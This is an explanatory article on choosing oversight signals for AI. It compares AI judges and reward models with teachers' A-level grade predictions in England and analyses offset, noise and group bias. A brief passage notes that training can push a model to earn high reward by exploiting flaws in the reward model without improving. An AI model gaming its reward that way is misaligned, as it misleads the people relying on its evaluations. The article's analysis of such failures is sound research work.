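# Human Judgment or Statistical Model: Choosing the Oversight Signal for AI Systems

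## What does the choice between human judges and statistical models involve?

Developers train, evaluate and correct AI systems using judgments of what those systems produce, such as that one answer is better than another, that a sentence is false, or that an action should not go ahead. A judgment used in this way is an oversight signal. It may be a label ("inaccurate"), a score (7 out of 10) or a ranking (this answer above that one), and it may come from a person or a statistical model. Statistical models range from a formula fitted to past exam results to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, instructed to mark another program's work. People and models both make mistakes, and a sensible choice between them depends on which mistakes can be measured and which of those can be corrected.

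In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) name three uses for an oversight signal: training, evaluation and monitoring. In training, the developer adjusts the system so that outputs with good ratings become more likely. Evaluation measures the system without changing it, for instance to find out what share of a chatbot's factual claims are true. In monitoring, a bad rating can block an answer or send a decision to a human while the system is in use. If a rater approves fluent falsehoods, evaluation scores will be too high and some bad answers will get through during monitoring. Training makes the problem worse, because the system learns to write more of whatever the rater approves.

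### Preference labels and AI judges

One standard way of training on human judgment starts from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate it with a case from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. A user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the user prefers that answer. Developers collect many such pairs and use them to fit a reward model, a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their rewards:

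$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, a person has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If the rewards differ by 1, the chance that the person prefers the higher-reward answer is about 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is about 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, training can drift toward answers that earn high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward model, without being any better.

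An AI judge replaces the human rater more directly. The developer gives a language model the user's question, one or more answers and a set of criteria, and asks for a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats, in which the judge scores a single answer, chooses between two, or grades an answer against a reference answer. The reference answer helps with facts that the judge may not reliably know. AI judges are cheaper and faster than people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

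The choice between human judges and statistical models is not clear-cut, because many of the models learned from people. Jain and colleagues expect this to continue, since even a developer who switched entirely to AI raters for training might still use human judgments to train and check those raters.

### Why teachers are a useful comparison

An 80% rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often the people are right, and for many human judgments nobody ever finds out. Teachers' predictions of exam results are an exception. A teacher records a predicted grade months before the exam, and anyone with both the prediction and the result can work out the size and direction of the error for each student.

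England produces many of these records. Students there usually take GCSEs, exams in a broad range of subjects, at 16. Those who stay on the academic route mostly take A levels at 18, typically in three subjects, with grades from A* down to E and U for ungraded. *Qualification results in England* (2026), from the exams regulator Ofqual, counts 835,950 A-level results for 320,505 students that summer. Students apply to university before the exams, through a national service called UCAS, with grades their teachers predict. According to Ofqual's *University admissions and A level attainment in 2017 and 2018* (2024), a student applies to up to five courses by January, universities mostly reply with offers conditional on grades such as ABB, and the student holds one offer as a firm choice and usually another as insurance. The August results settle which place, if any, the student gets, and those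 without one can look for leftover places through clearing. UCAS has decided to keep the five choices and the insurance offer, and has set mid-January deadlines for 2028 and 2029, as McVitty reported in *Continuity and efficiency are UCAS’ watchwords as it confirms no major changes* (2026).

The comparison is of limited use for AI oversight, where there is often no later outcome to check judgments against and the human label stands in for the truth. In a careful fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, three specially trained raters labelled each sentence, and the researchers used the majority verdict as the "golden" label for scoring all other ratings, human or machine. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but a rating still counted as "correct" only if it matched the verdict of at least two of the three raters.

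In other settings, human labels are less reliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) objects to testing AI judges by their agreement with human preferences, because annotators are biased and often disagree with each other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of such a bias, noting that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. If most labellers do this, an AI judge that does the same will score higher than one that does not. Developers can make a similar mistake by treating the AI judge's verdicts as true. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most evaluation pipelines either do this or apply rough corrections that do not model the judge's errors.

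How much this limit matters varies with the task. Programs can be run against tests and proofs can be run through a proof checker, so a human rater's opinion of either can be checked against something close to an exam. By contrast, Jain and colleagues mention moral reasoning as a domain where there may be no good way to get golden labels. In such cases, the teacher record is mainly a guide to the errors we should expect but can't see.

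### Target, offset and noise

The target is the quantity an assessor is trying to judge, such as the exam grade a student will get or whether a sentence is true. An assessor who seems to miss the target may have been instructed to judge a different one. *Predicted grades*, UCAS's guidance to schools, defines a predicted grade as the one an applicant is likely to achieve "in positive circumstances". Some students will have a bad day in the exam, so a teacher who follows this definition exactly will tend to predict higher grades than students get. Part of that gap reflects the difference between the two targets. AI raters' instructions raise the same problem, because a rater who picks the more helpful of two answers has not necessarily picked the true one.

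In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a measurement, equal to a true value plus an error, an idea they borrow from survey research and psychology. They split the error by source. Some of it arises because an item is hard for everybody. Some comes from an annotator's stable tendencies. In one of the paper's illustrations, an annotator without medical expertise wrongly rejects a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, and does so again on a second attempt. Some error comes and goes with tiredness or distraction, as when an annotator accepts on one occasion that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and denies it on another.

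Two simpler terms will do for most purposes. An offset is an error in the same direction and of the same size for everyone. Noise is error that varies unpredictably from case to case and shrinks when one averages independent judgments. (On subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, Chew and colleagues allow that the true label may itself differ between annotators, in which case some of what looks like noise is real disagreement and averaging destroys it.)

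For an assessor whose errors consist of an offset and noise,

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{offset}^2 + \text{noise variance}$$

Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so large errors count for more than small ones. Each error can be written as b + e, where b is a constant offset and e is noise that averages zero. Its square is b² + 2be + e². Over many cases the middle term averages to zero, so the mean squared error is b² plus the average of e².

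Suppose assessor A overrates every student by 5 marks, with noise of standard deviation 3. A's mean squared error is 25 + 9 = 34. Assessor B has no such offset but is noisier, with a standard deviation of 5, so B's mean squared error is 25. Anyone who had to use the marks as given should prefer B. But once A's offset is known, subtracting 5 from each of A's marks reduces A's error to 9.

B's error can't be subtracted in this way, but averaging would reduce it. The average of three independent assessors like B has an error of about 8.3. Averaging doesn't fix A's original problem, because a hundred assessors who all overrate by 5 marks still overrate by 5 marks on average.

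Estimating A's offset takes few results. The average miss over 36 students estimates it with a standard error of half a mark, which adds only 0.25 to the corrected error of 9. If only human labels are available for comparison, instead of results, the calculation gives the difference between two offsets, so an AI judge that scores as generously as its raters will appear to have no offset.

### The right order and the right grade

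*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) uses a deliberately extreme example to distinguish two kinds of accuracy. Absolute accuracy is the share of exact grades a teacher predicts correctly, while relative accuracy concerns only the order of the students. In the example, a teacher predicts A*, A, B, C, D and E for six students, who get A, B, C, D, E and U. The teacher's absolute accuracy is zero, but their relative accuracy is perfect. Every prediction is one grade too high, so lowering each by one grade makes all six correct.

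Ofqual used the example to justify asking schools for rank orders as well as grades when the 2020 exams did not take place. Another reason, from Donald Laming's work on human judgment, was that people compare two concrete things more accurately than a concrete thing with an abstract one. Teachers can put two students' work side by side, but their idea of "a grade B performance" varies with their experience.

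Preference training benefits from the same fact. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their formula predicts which answer a person will choose using only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of its predictions. A rater who is equally generous to every answer therefore does no harm, because the generosity cancels out within each pair.

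The drawback is that the reward model learns how answers rank but not how good each one is, so it can place one answer above another when both are bad. A university filling a fixed number of places may mostly need the order of applicants, but a student deciding whether an offer of ABB is realistic needs the actual grades. Monitoring is closer to the student's position, because knowing that an answer is the better of two does not establish that it is safe to release.

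### Errors that subtraction leaves behind

Group bias is a difference in judgment between groups whose members are equal on the target. If A instead overrates half the students by 8 marks and the other half by 2, the average is still 5, but subtracting 5 leaves the first half 3 marks too high and the second 3 marks too low. The mean squared error is then 9 + 9 = 18, twice the result of the simple calculation. The ranking is wrong too, because students in the first half end up on average 6 marks ahead of students in the second who deserve the same mark. An analyst can subtract 8 and 2 separately only if somebody has recorded which group each student belongs to and thought to compare the groups.

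Group bias can also apply to answers, as when a rater favours confident answers over hesitant ones that are equally true. Comparing answers in pairs does not cancel this bias when one answer is confident and the other hesitant, so it enters the reward model.

An expectancy effect is a different problem because the assessor's judgment changes the outcome being predicted. Suppose a student would have scored 66, but the teacher expects 60 and sets easier work, and the student scores 60 as a result. The recorded error is zero, and subtracting the teacher's average error does not restore the six lost marks.

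## How accurate are teachers' predictions, and why do they run high?

Teachers predict about half of individual A-level grades correctly, and most of their errors are too high. *Investigating the Accuracy of Predicted A Level Grades* (Everett and Papageorgiou, 2011) compared 219,744 predictions sent to UCAS for 2009 entry with the grades students received. The prediction was exactly right in 51.7% of cases, too high in 41.7% and too low in 6.6%. Almost 90% were within one grade. The sample left out failed exams, so accuracy across all exams was probably a little lower.

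Predictions look much less accurate for whole sets of grades. *Predicted grades: accuracy and impact* (Wyness, 2016) used UCAS data on 858,835 applicants from 2013 to 2015. Wyness scored each grade from 6 for an A* down to 1 for an E, and compared the predicted and achieved totals for each applicant's best three A levels. Only 16% of applicants got exactly their predicted total, while 75% fell short of it.

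A later analysis by UCAS covers 106,940 applicants in England, all aged 18, who applied in 2019 with three predicted A levels. On average, their results were a combined 2.45 grades below prediction across the three subjects, and 79.9% fell short. An applicant predicted AAA typically got something between ABB and BBB.

### One grade or three

*The accuracy of forecast grades for OCR A levels in June 2014* (Gill and Benton, 2015) examines forecasts that teachers sent to the exam board OCR. Teachers got 43% of individual grades right. For students taking three OCR A levels, they got all three grades right 13% of the time and the total right 23% of the time. The total was right more often because a forecast that is too high in one subject can cancel one that is too low in another.

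| Predictions | Source | Exactly right | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single grades sent to UCAS, 2009 | Everett and Papageorgiou | 51.7% | 41.7% | 6.6% |
| Single grades sent to OCR, 2014 | Gill and Benton | 43.1% | 43.2% | 13.7% |
| Three-grade totals sent to OCR, 2014 | Gill and Benton | 23.2% | 57.0% | 19.8% |
| Three-grade totals sent to UCAS, 2013–15 | Wyness | 16.1% | 75.4% | 8.5% |

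Accuracy is lower for three grades than for one mostly because all three predictions must be right. If teachers are right 43% of the time and their errors in different subjects are unrelated, they will get all three right 0.43³ = 8% of the time. The actual figure is 13%, which suggests that some students are easier to predict than others in every subject.

Adding grades also makes optimism more visible. If teachers over-predict by an average of half a grade per subject, the total over three subjects is one and a half grades too high. Random errors that are independent across subjects grow more slowly, by a factor of √3 (about 1.7), because they partly cancel.

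Wyness's data allow a rough estimate of how much a simple correction could help. If everyone in the lowest band is counted as exactly five points short, students fall short of their predicted totals by about 1.7 points on average, and the mean squared error is about 5.6. The square of the average shortfall is 2.8, so optimism accounts for about half of the squared error. Lowering every predicted total by two points would raise the share exactly right from 16% to 22.5%, and the share within one point from 45% to 61%. That is a large gain, but more than three quarters of the totals would still be wrong.

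The evidence gives little support for a correction that grows steadily as the predicted grade falls. Everett and Papageorgiou grouped grades by what teachers had predicted, which is all an admissions officer has to go on, and found that 36% of predicted As were too high, against 49% of Bs, 47% of Cs and 35% of Ds. The data omit fails, which makes predictions of the lower grades look somewhat more accurate than they were. Grouping students by their results shows a larger gap for weaker students. Applicants who achieved only 3 points, equivalent to EEE, had an average prediction of 8, or CCD. However, this grouping exaggerates the pattern, because the group with the worst results contains many students who did unusually badly on the day.

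### Putting students in order

Teachers do better at ranking students. Recent studies reviewed in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades. Studies up to 1997 commonly found weaker correlations, between 0.45 and 0.79. Predicting every grade too high by the same amount would not lower the correlation, which is 1 when grades rise exactly in step with predictions and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

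Research on teachers' judgments more generally finds weaker correlations than the A-level figures. *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) pooled 122 studies that compared teachers' judgments of 85,878 students with an outside measure, usually a standardised test. The average correlation was 0.58. An earlier meta-analysis of 75 studies (Südkamp and colleagues, 2012) found a mean of 0.63 and a median of 0.53. Part of the difference may be that A-level teachers spend two years preparing students for a known exam. Südkamp and colleagues found that teachers were more accurate when they knew which test researchers would compare their judgments with.

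Accuracy also varies a good deal between studies. Kaufmann estimates that the middle 80% of true correlations run from 0.42 to 0.74. School subject does not explain the spread, since the averages for mathematics and language were almost identical.

There is less evidence on individual teachers. In *An investigation of A level teachers' methods when estimating student grades*, Child and Wilson (2015) asked volunteer teachers to predict grades for their own classes and place each student within the grade. For the 14 teachers who supplied predictions, the correlation between predicted and actual rank ranged from 0.47 to 1.00, with a median of 0.85. Both extremes came from small classes, with three students behind the 1.00 and nine behind the 0.47. The teacher of the nine had predicted an A for eight of them and an A* for the other, and students that close together are hard to rank.

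### Errors in the exam grade

Some of the mismatch between predictions and results comes from inconsistent exam marking. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2018) estimates how often students receive the "definitive" grade, the one that follows from senior examiners' marks. Using Ofqual's figures, HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* calculates that about 81 in 100 students taking maths, further maths and physics get the definitive grade in all three, compared with about 20 in 100 students taking English language, English literature and history. Even if a teacher predicted every definitive grade correctly, the predictions would therefore match all three awarded grades for only about a fifth of the second group.

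Marking errors limit how accurate any predictor can be, including a statistical model. They don't explain why teachers' predictions run high, because they raise some grades and lower others. They also don't explain many of the predictions that are wrong by two or more grades. The education magazine Tes reports that, in every qualification Ofqual examined, the probability of a student receiving a grade within one grade of the definitive one was above 0.95.

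Errors in a test also hold down the correlation between judgments and results. If a test has reliability R, meaning that a share R of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between students, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}$$

where r_true is the judge's correlation with students' real attainment. In the studies where Kaufmann could find the figure, average test reliability was 0.86. Even a perfect judge would then reach a correlation of only 0.93. Correcting for errors in the test raises the average for teachers from 0.58 to 0.62, and correcting for inconsistency in the teachers' own judgments as well raises it to 0.65.

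### Why predictions run high

Murphy (1981) had already found in *O-level grades and teachers' estimates as predictors of the A-level results* that teachers over-predicted on average. Teachers may misjudge students, or they may knowingly give a higher grade than they expect.

There is good evidence that many teachers knowingly predict too high. *Exploring gaps in teacher judgements and the implications for university admissions* (Cassagneau-Francis, 2024) notes that the official guidance encourages this. In a survey of 565 teachers and advisers in England, 41% told UCAS that their school's predictions were "stretching" or "highly aspirational". Nearly three quarters said that the entry requirements of a student's first-choice course were important in making the prediction. Those requirements are weak evidence of how the student will do in the exam, but they matter a great deal to a teacher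 trying to secure an offer. Staff at sixth form colleges were less likely to report either practice, and their students' results were closer to the predictions than those of similar students at academies, by about 0.3 of a grade across three A levels.

Some teachers in Child and Wilson's study said that their predictions were often deliberately optimistic, to motivate students and because students were competing for university places. One teacher's school set the target one grade above what a statistical package predicted.

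Teachers' predictions seem to be less optimistic when less depends on them, as we would expect if the optimism is partly a choice. Gill and Benton studied forecasts that teachers sent to an exam board in May, after universities had received their predictions. These forecasts were about one grade too high across three A levels, compared with about 1.7 grades in the UCAS data for overlapping years. Lower stakes may not explain the whole gap, because teachers also knew more by May and the two groups of students differed.

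GCSE predictions, which do not go to universities, are even less optimistic. FFT Education Datalab compared about a million predictions from 740 schools with results and found average differences of a quarter of a grade or less in almost every subject. Individual predictions were still often wrong. In English literature, the average difference was close to zero, but only 34% of predictions matched the result. Some schools may have collected their predictions after the exams, which would make the average differences smaller.

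Where GCSE predictions run high, the excess is largest at the grade that matters most. For years a C in English was the standard pass, and schools' public ratings depended on it. Ofqual found that teachers predicted a C or above for 77.2% of the 332,300 students who took GCSE English in 2011, but only 65.2% achieved it, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points at grade A and 1.5 at grade F. Many students were close to the C boundary, which would widen the gap there even if teachers were equally generous at every grade.

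Teachers have little reason to predict cautiously. Wyness points out that a low prediction may discourage a student and makes an offer less likely. The harm from a high prediction comes later and affects the student, not the teacher. UCAS modelled an applicant predicted AAA for a fairly typical course and found that the chance of acceptance was much lower if the applicant finished three grades below prediction rather than two. The average shortfall in 2019 was between two and three grades.

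The evidence on pressure from parents is weaker. Tes' *Cambridge Assessment research finds that half of teachers' grade predictions are wrong* reports that some school leaders feared this pressure would grow as schools dropped AS levels, the exams students used to take halfway through A-levels, but it offers no measurement of this. Holmes, Churchward and colleagues' *Centre Judgements* (2021) reports interviews with 54 teaching staff about the grades they gave when the government cancelled exams in 2020. Most had been shielded from parents while they made their judgments, but they still felt responsible for students' futures, and many gave students near a grade boundary the benefit of the doubt.

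Those interviews also show why predictions can run high even when teachers are asked to be realistic. Ofqual had asked for the grade each student would most likely have got, yet almost all the teachers said they had generally predicted performance on a "good day". Even a teacher who follows the instruction exactly can predict grades that are too high overall. If ten students each have a 60% chance of a B, a 30% chance of a C and a 10% chance of an A, then B is the most likely grade for each of them, but on average three will get a C and only one an A. Rounding up makes the error larger. If ten students each have a 45% chance of a B and a 55% chance of a C, and the teacher predicts a B for all of them, on average more than half will fall short.

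Honest uncertainty also seems to push predictions up. Child and Wilson summarise three studies of OCR forecasts, published in 2011, 2013 and 2015, in which the share exactly right fell from 55% to 48% to 43%. Gill and Benton suggest that the last drop may reflect the end of January exams, which had given teachers results for parts of the course. Over the three studies, the share of forecasts that were too high rose from 33% to 43%, while the share too low rose only from 12% to 14%. If teachers had merely become less certain, both kinds of error should have grown noticeably. Teachers with less information seem to resolve their doubts in the student's favour.

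### Offsets that differ between schools

Optimism that varies from school to school is harder to correct than optimism that is the same everywhere. In the 2019 data, UCAS found that differences between schools accounted for 18.9% of the variation in the gap between predictions and results. Some of this reflected measurable factors such as students' GCSE results and backgrounds, but after UCAS adjusted for them, a school at the 80th percentile still had a gap 0.71 of a grade larger than a school at the 20th. Subtracting the national average gap from every prediction leaves that difference in place, so students from more optimistic schools still rank too high.

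Correcting for this requires results from each school, which UCAS has begun to supply in reports that compare a school's past predictions with its students' results. The reports use 2024 data to inform predictions for 2026, and that two-year gap matters if teachers' optimism is changing. UCAS describes a "growing difference" between predictions and results in Tes' *Ucas pilot aims to improve accuracy of predicted grades*.

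A school's offset is harder to estimate when the school has few applicants. The 2019 sample averaged about 43 applicants per school. If gaps vary between students about as much as they did in Wyness's data, 43 results give an estimate of the offset with a standard error of about a quarter of a grade. With five applicants, the standard error is about 0.7 of a grade, as large as the difference between schools that the correction is meant to remove. Similarly, a developer who collects scores from many human raters needs a fair number of each rater's scores on items with known answers to correct for that rater's generosity. If a rater has scored only five such items, it may be better to correct their scores only partly or not at all.

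## Do teachers judge some groups of students differently?

Teachers judge some groups of students differently, but most of the gaps are small, and their direction often depends on how researchers measure them. Researchers can compare how far predictions exceed results, on average, in each group, or they can match students who got the same result and see which group had the higher predictions. The two methods can give opposite answers from the same records.

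Maragkou's *Tracing the Origins of Gender Bias in Teacher Grading* uses records of students in England who applied to university between 2017 and 2019. Among students who got the same grade in A level psychology, teachers had predicted higher grades for the girls. On average, though, teachers over-predicted boys by more, at 0.85 of a grade compared with 0.77 for girls. This is partly because girls did better in the subject, and there is less room to over-predict students who do well. Teachers cannot over-predict a student who gets an A*, because there is no higher grade.

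### Average errors by group

On average, teachers over-predict the grades of Black, Asian and poorer students by more than those of white and better-off students. In *Equality impact assessment*, a review for Ofqual, Lee and Walter (2020) report Everett and Papageorgiou's findings on predictions made in 2009. Of the predicted grades, 54% were too high for Black applicants, 47% for Asian applicants and 40% for white applicants. The share was 50% for the lowest social class and 36% for the highest.

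The pattern was still there ten years later. Among about 171,000 students who applied in the 2018–19 cycle, predictions were 1.07 grades too high per subject for Black students, 1.00 for Asian students and 0.77 for white students. They were 1.01 grades too high for students from the most deprived areas and 0.72 for those from the least deprived.

The ceiling at A* creates some of these differences, because a prediction can exceed a low result by more than a high one. Comparing students with similar GCSE scores, A-level subjects and university choices reduces the gap in overprediction between the most and least deprived areas from 0.29 of a grade to 0.17. Before adjustments, private schools overpredict the least, by 0.72 of a grade, but their students tend to get very good results. After a fuller set of adjustments, which includes students' backgrounds, private schools overpredict the most,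 by 0.90 of a grade.

Disadvantaged students with high results may be an exception to the general pattern. According to Lee and Walter, Wyness found that high attainers from disadvantaged areas were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to be under-predicted than high attainers from the most advantaged areas. Among low attainers, the most disadvantaged were 0.3 points less likely to be under-predicted. Both differences are very small, but a high attainer who is under-predicted may not apply to a course that would have accepted them.

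The gender gap is clearest when researchers match students on their results. Konstantina Maragkou and colleagues at Cambridge and Bristol compared girls and boys with the same A-level grades in ten subjects. *‘Bias’ in predicted A-level grades casts doubt on admissions role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) puts the sample at 351,373 students. Girls' predicted grades were on average between a tenth and a fifth of a grade higher. Because teachers predict whole grades, this is equivalent to predicting one extra grade for between one in ten and one in five girls. The University of Cambridge reports gaps of 0.17 of a grade in physics and 0.13 in sociology, and larger gaps among lower-achieving students.

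Matching students on their exam results seems fairer than comparing averages, because teachers have the same room to overestimate each of the matched students. But errors in the exam create a separate problem for matching.

### How exam errors can look like bias

Suppose one group of students has a mean ability of 60 and another has a mean of 50, and the exam has a reliability of 0.8 within each group, so a fifth of the variation in each group's scores is luck. Now take the students who scored 70. Some of them really are at that level, while others had a good day. In the weaker group, students with an ability of 70 are rarer, so luck explains more of the high scores. If abilities and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a student's ability is

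$$\text{expected ability} = \text{group mean} + 0.8 \times (\text{score} - \text{group mean})$$

For students who scored 70, this gives 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 68 in the stronger group and 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66 in the weaker group. A teacher who knew every student's ability exactly and reported it honestly would therefore predict 2 marks less for those in the weaker group. A researcher who matched students on their exam scores would conclude that the teacher was biased.

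The false gap is 2 marks at every score. But the teacher's average error is zero in both groups, so simply comparing average errors would have correctly shown no difference.

van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2024), in *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, give a general formula for the gap in favour of the stronger group:

$$\text{apparent gap} = \text{real bias} + \gamma\,\delta\,(1 - \lambda)$$

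Here γ is how much the teacher's judgment rises with each extra mark of ability, δ is the difference in average ability between the groups, and λ is the reliability of the exam within groups. In the example, the false part of the gap is 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 2 marks. A teacher who favoured the weaker group by 1 mark would still seem biased against it by 1 mark.

Some modern tests adjust for luck by pulling extreme scores towards the average. Van Huizen and colleagues show that this does not remove the false gap. In the example, if the overall mean is 55, the adjustment turns a 70 into a 67 for students in both groups, but the teacher's judgments of them still average 68 in the stronger group and 66 in the weaker one.

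Van Huizen and colleagues measured the effect among 148,019 pupils in the Netherlands, where primary school teachers recommend a type of secondary school for each pupil at about age 12. At the same test score, pupils whose parents' income was one standard deviation higher were 2.8 percentage points more likely to get a recommendation for at least the college track, the middle of three main tracks. To separate ability from luck, the researchers compared each pupil's scores on different tests, since good luck on one test should not carry over to another. Errors in the test explained between 35% and 43% of the gap, depending on the method, and left more than half of it unexplained.

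Errors in exam grades may matter more for predicted grades in England. Maragkou found that, among students with the same A-level grade, teachers predicted lower grades for Black students and students from poorer backgrounds in most subjects, although teachers over-predict both groups' grades by more on average. When Maragkou used earlier exam results to correct for errors in the A-level grades, the gap often reversed.

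The same correction changed the gender gap as the formula predicts. In *Gender gaps in teacher grades for university admissions* (Maragkou, 2025), it made the advantage for girls slightly larger in subjects where they score lower, such as chemistry and maths, and smaller in geography, psychology and sociology, where they score higher. Girls still had an advantage after the correction, so exam errors do not explain the whole gap.

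A developer who tests an AI judge for group bias can make the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot's medical answers are worse on average than its cooking answers, and human scores for both are noisy. Among answers with the same human score, an unbiased AI judge will tend to rate the medical ones lower. A second, independent human score for each answer would help show how much of the difference comes from noise in the human scores.

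### Teachers' marks and blind marks

Students can improve or fall behind between a teacher's prediction and the exam. Studies that compare a teacher's assessment of current work with a test taken at about the same time largely avoid this problem. Lee and Newton (2021), in *Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment*, reviewed 22 such studies for Ofqual. Teachers favoured girls over boys with the same test results more often than the reverse. In British studies, they also tended to rate poorer students below better-off students with the same results. Findings on ethnicity went in both directions.

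The largest study in the review, Burgess and Greaves (2013), used more than two million pairs of teacher assessments and test levels for 11-year-olds in England. In English, teachers rated Black and Pakistani pupils lower than white pupils with the same test level and similar other characteristics, but rated Indian and Chinese pupils higher.

Lee and Newton show how much the result for Indian pupils depends on the adjustments. Before any adjustment, teachers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to under-rate an Indian pupil than a white pupil. Teachers under-rate high attainers more often, and comparing pupils with the same test level reduced the gap to 1.7 points. It fell to almost zero after further adjustment for characteristics such as special educational needs and eligibility for free school meals. Indian pupils were also more likely to attend schools that under-rated everybody. Within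 the same school, teachers were 1.8 points *less* likely to under-rate an Indian pupil than a similar white pupil.

Lavy (2008) compared teachers' assessments of Israeli students with blind state exams, which outside examiners set and marked. In an invented example, girls average 72 from their teachers and 68 in the exam, while boys average 66 and 65. Girls gain 4 marks and boys gain 1, so the difference in favour of girls is 3 marks. Subtracting each group's exam average removes any difference in ability, provided both assessments measure the same thing in the same way. Lavy found a difference in favour of girls in both maths and English.

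Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic gaps in teacher judgement*, point out that this is a strong condition. An unbiased teacher will appear to favour girls if girls have better verbal skills and the teacher's assessment is partly spoken, or if girls do worse under exam pressure.

*Gender Differences in Teacher Grading across School Subjects* (Otten, 2026) also compares teachers' grades with anonymously marked tests, using German data. It found that the differences favoured girls across six subjects and were largest in German and maths. The maths result is hard to explain by a stereotype that boys are better at maths, because that should shift teachers' grades in boys' favour.

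The most consistent finding in this research is that teachers rate pupils with special educational needs lower than other pupils with similar test scores. Lee and Newton report this gap in nearly every analysis that looked for it. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) also describes it as the largest and most consistent effect in earlier studies, though still relatively small. These pupils tend to score lower on tests, so matching them with other pupils on noisy test scores would produce some gap even if teachers were unbiased. Lee and Newton also raise the possibility that teachers prepare these pupils more narrowly for the test. The pupils' scores would then overstate what they know, and an accurate teacher would seem to under-rate them.

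Other group effects are small and inconsistent across subjects, according to Lee and Walter. In one study of 11-year-olds, teachers' assessments and test results differed by more than one level in only 57 of 16,087 comparisons. Some English studies may understate disagreement, because teachers could see the test results before finalising their assessments. But Lee and Newton warn that journals may be more likely to publish studies that find a gap.

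Teachers over-predict disadvantaged students' exam grades by more than other students', but often mark their current work less generously. Much of this apparent contradiction may come from the methods used. Studies of over-prediction mostly compare average errors, and the grade ceiling then makes teachers look more generous to lower-scoring groups. Studies of current work usually match pupils on test scores, and errors in those scores make teachers look harsher towards the same groups. When Maragkou matched A-level students on their results, the predictions also seemed harsh towards poorer students, until Maragkou corrected for exam errors.

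The method may not explain everything. Wyness found that Black applicants were less likely than white applicants to have their grades under-predicted, even after adjusting for other characteristics. The false gap from exam errors is also the same at every score, so it cannot by itself explain why disadvantage seems to lower the predictions of high attainers but not of low attainers. The tasks differ too. A prediction can help a student get a university place, and a teacher may be more willing to raise it for a student with fewer advantages. A teacher assessing an 11-year-old has less reason to be generous.

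### Grade boundaries and random names

Cassagneau-Francis and colleagues looked for bias without using a second test. They used centre assessment grades, which schools gave in place of the 2020 exams, and the schools' rankings of students within each grade. They compared the lowest-ranked student in one grade with the highest-ranked student in the grade below. These two students should be close in ability, so if teachers ignored gender, girls should be about equally common on both sides of the boundary.

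Girls made up 50.8% of the students just below a boundary and 54.0% of those just above it. The share of white students was 1.9 percentage points higher just above the boundary than just below it, and the share of students eligible for free school meals was 1.7 points lower. Adjusting for GCSE results reduced the gaps to 2.3 points for girls, 1.2 for white students and 0.9 for students eligible for free school meals.

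The weakness of this design is that teachers may put a boundary where there is a real drop in achievement. If girls are stronger on average, more of them will then be just above it. GCSE results are an imperfect measure of a student's level two years later, so adjusting for them may not remove the whole difference. A later version of the study, *Measuring systematic gaps in teacher judgement* (Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues, 2026), again reports bias in favour of girls and white students, and also finds that students just above a boundary were more likely to go to university. Another version of the abstract names higher-income students in place of white students, which suggests that the gender result is the firmest. Ofqual compared the 2020 grades with earlier exam grades and found no systematic disadvantage to particular groups.

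Experiments can test for bias more directly by giving teachers identical work under different names or descriptions, so that any consistent difference in marks must come from the label. The older experiments that Lee and Walter summarise disagree on the direction of bias. Spear (1984) found that science teachers gave higher marks to work they believed a boy had written. Fajardo (1985) attached fake admission forms to essays, and teachers rated the essays higher when they believed the writer was Black than when the form gave no ethnicity. The Scottish Examination Board (1992) found no gender or ethnic bias in marking English scripts, but markers gave higher marks to history scripts they thought girls had written. Baird (1998) found no gender bias in marking A-level English literature and chemistry.

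Cassagneau-Francis and colleagues cite Hanna and Linden (2012) as a later example of randomising student characteristics, but note that such experiments often cover limited populations and their results may not apply elsewhere. Marking a stranger's script also differs a lot from predicting an A-level grade. A teacher who has taught a student for more than a year may pay less attention to the student's name, but has seen much more of their behaviour.

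### Halo or information?

If a gap remains after careful adjustments, it may come from a stereotype, such as an assumption that boys are careless. It may also come from a halo effect, in which a good impression of a student's conduct or general ability raises the teacher's opinion of their physics. Or the teacher may know something about students' effort and behaviour that the test does not measure.

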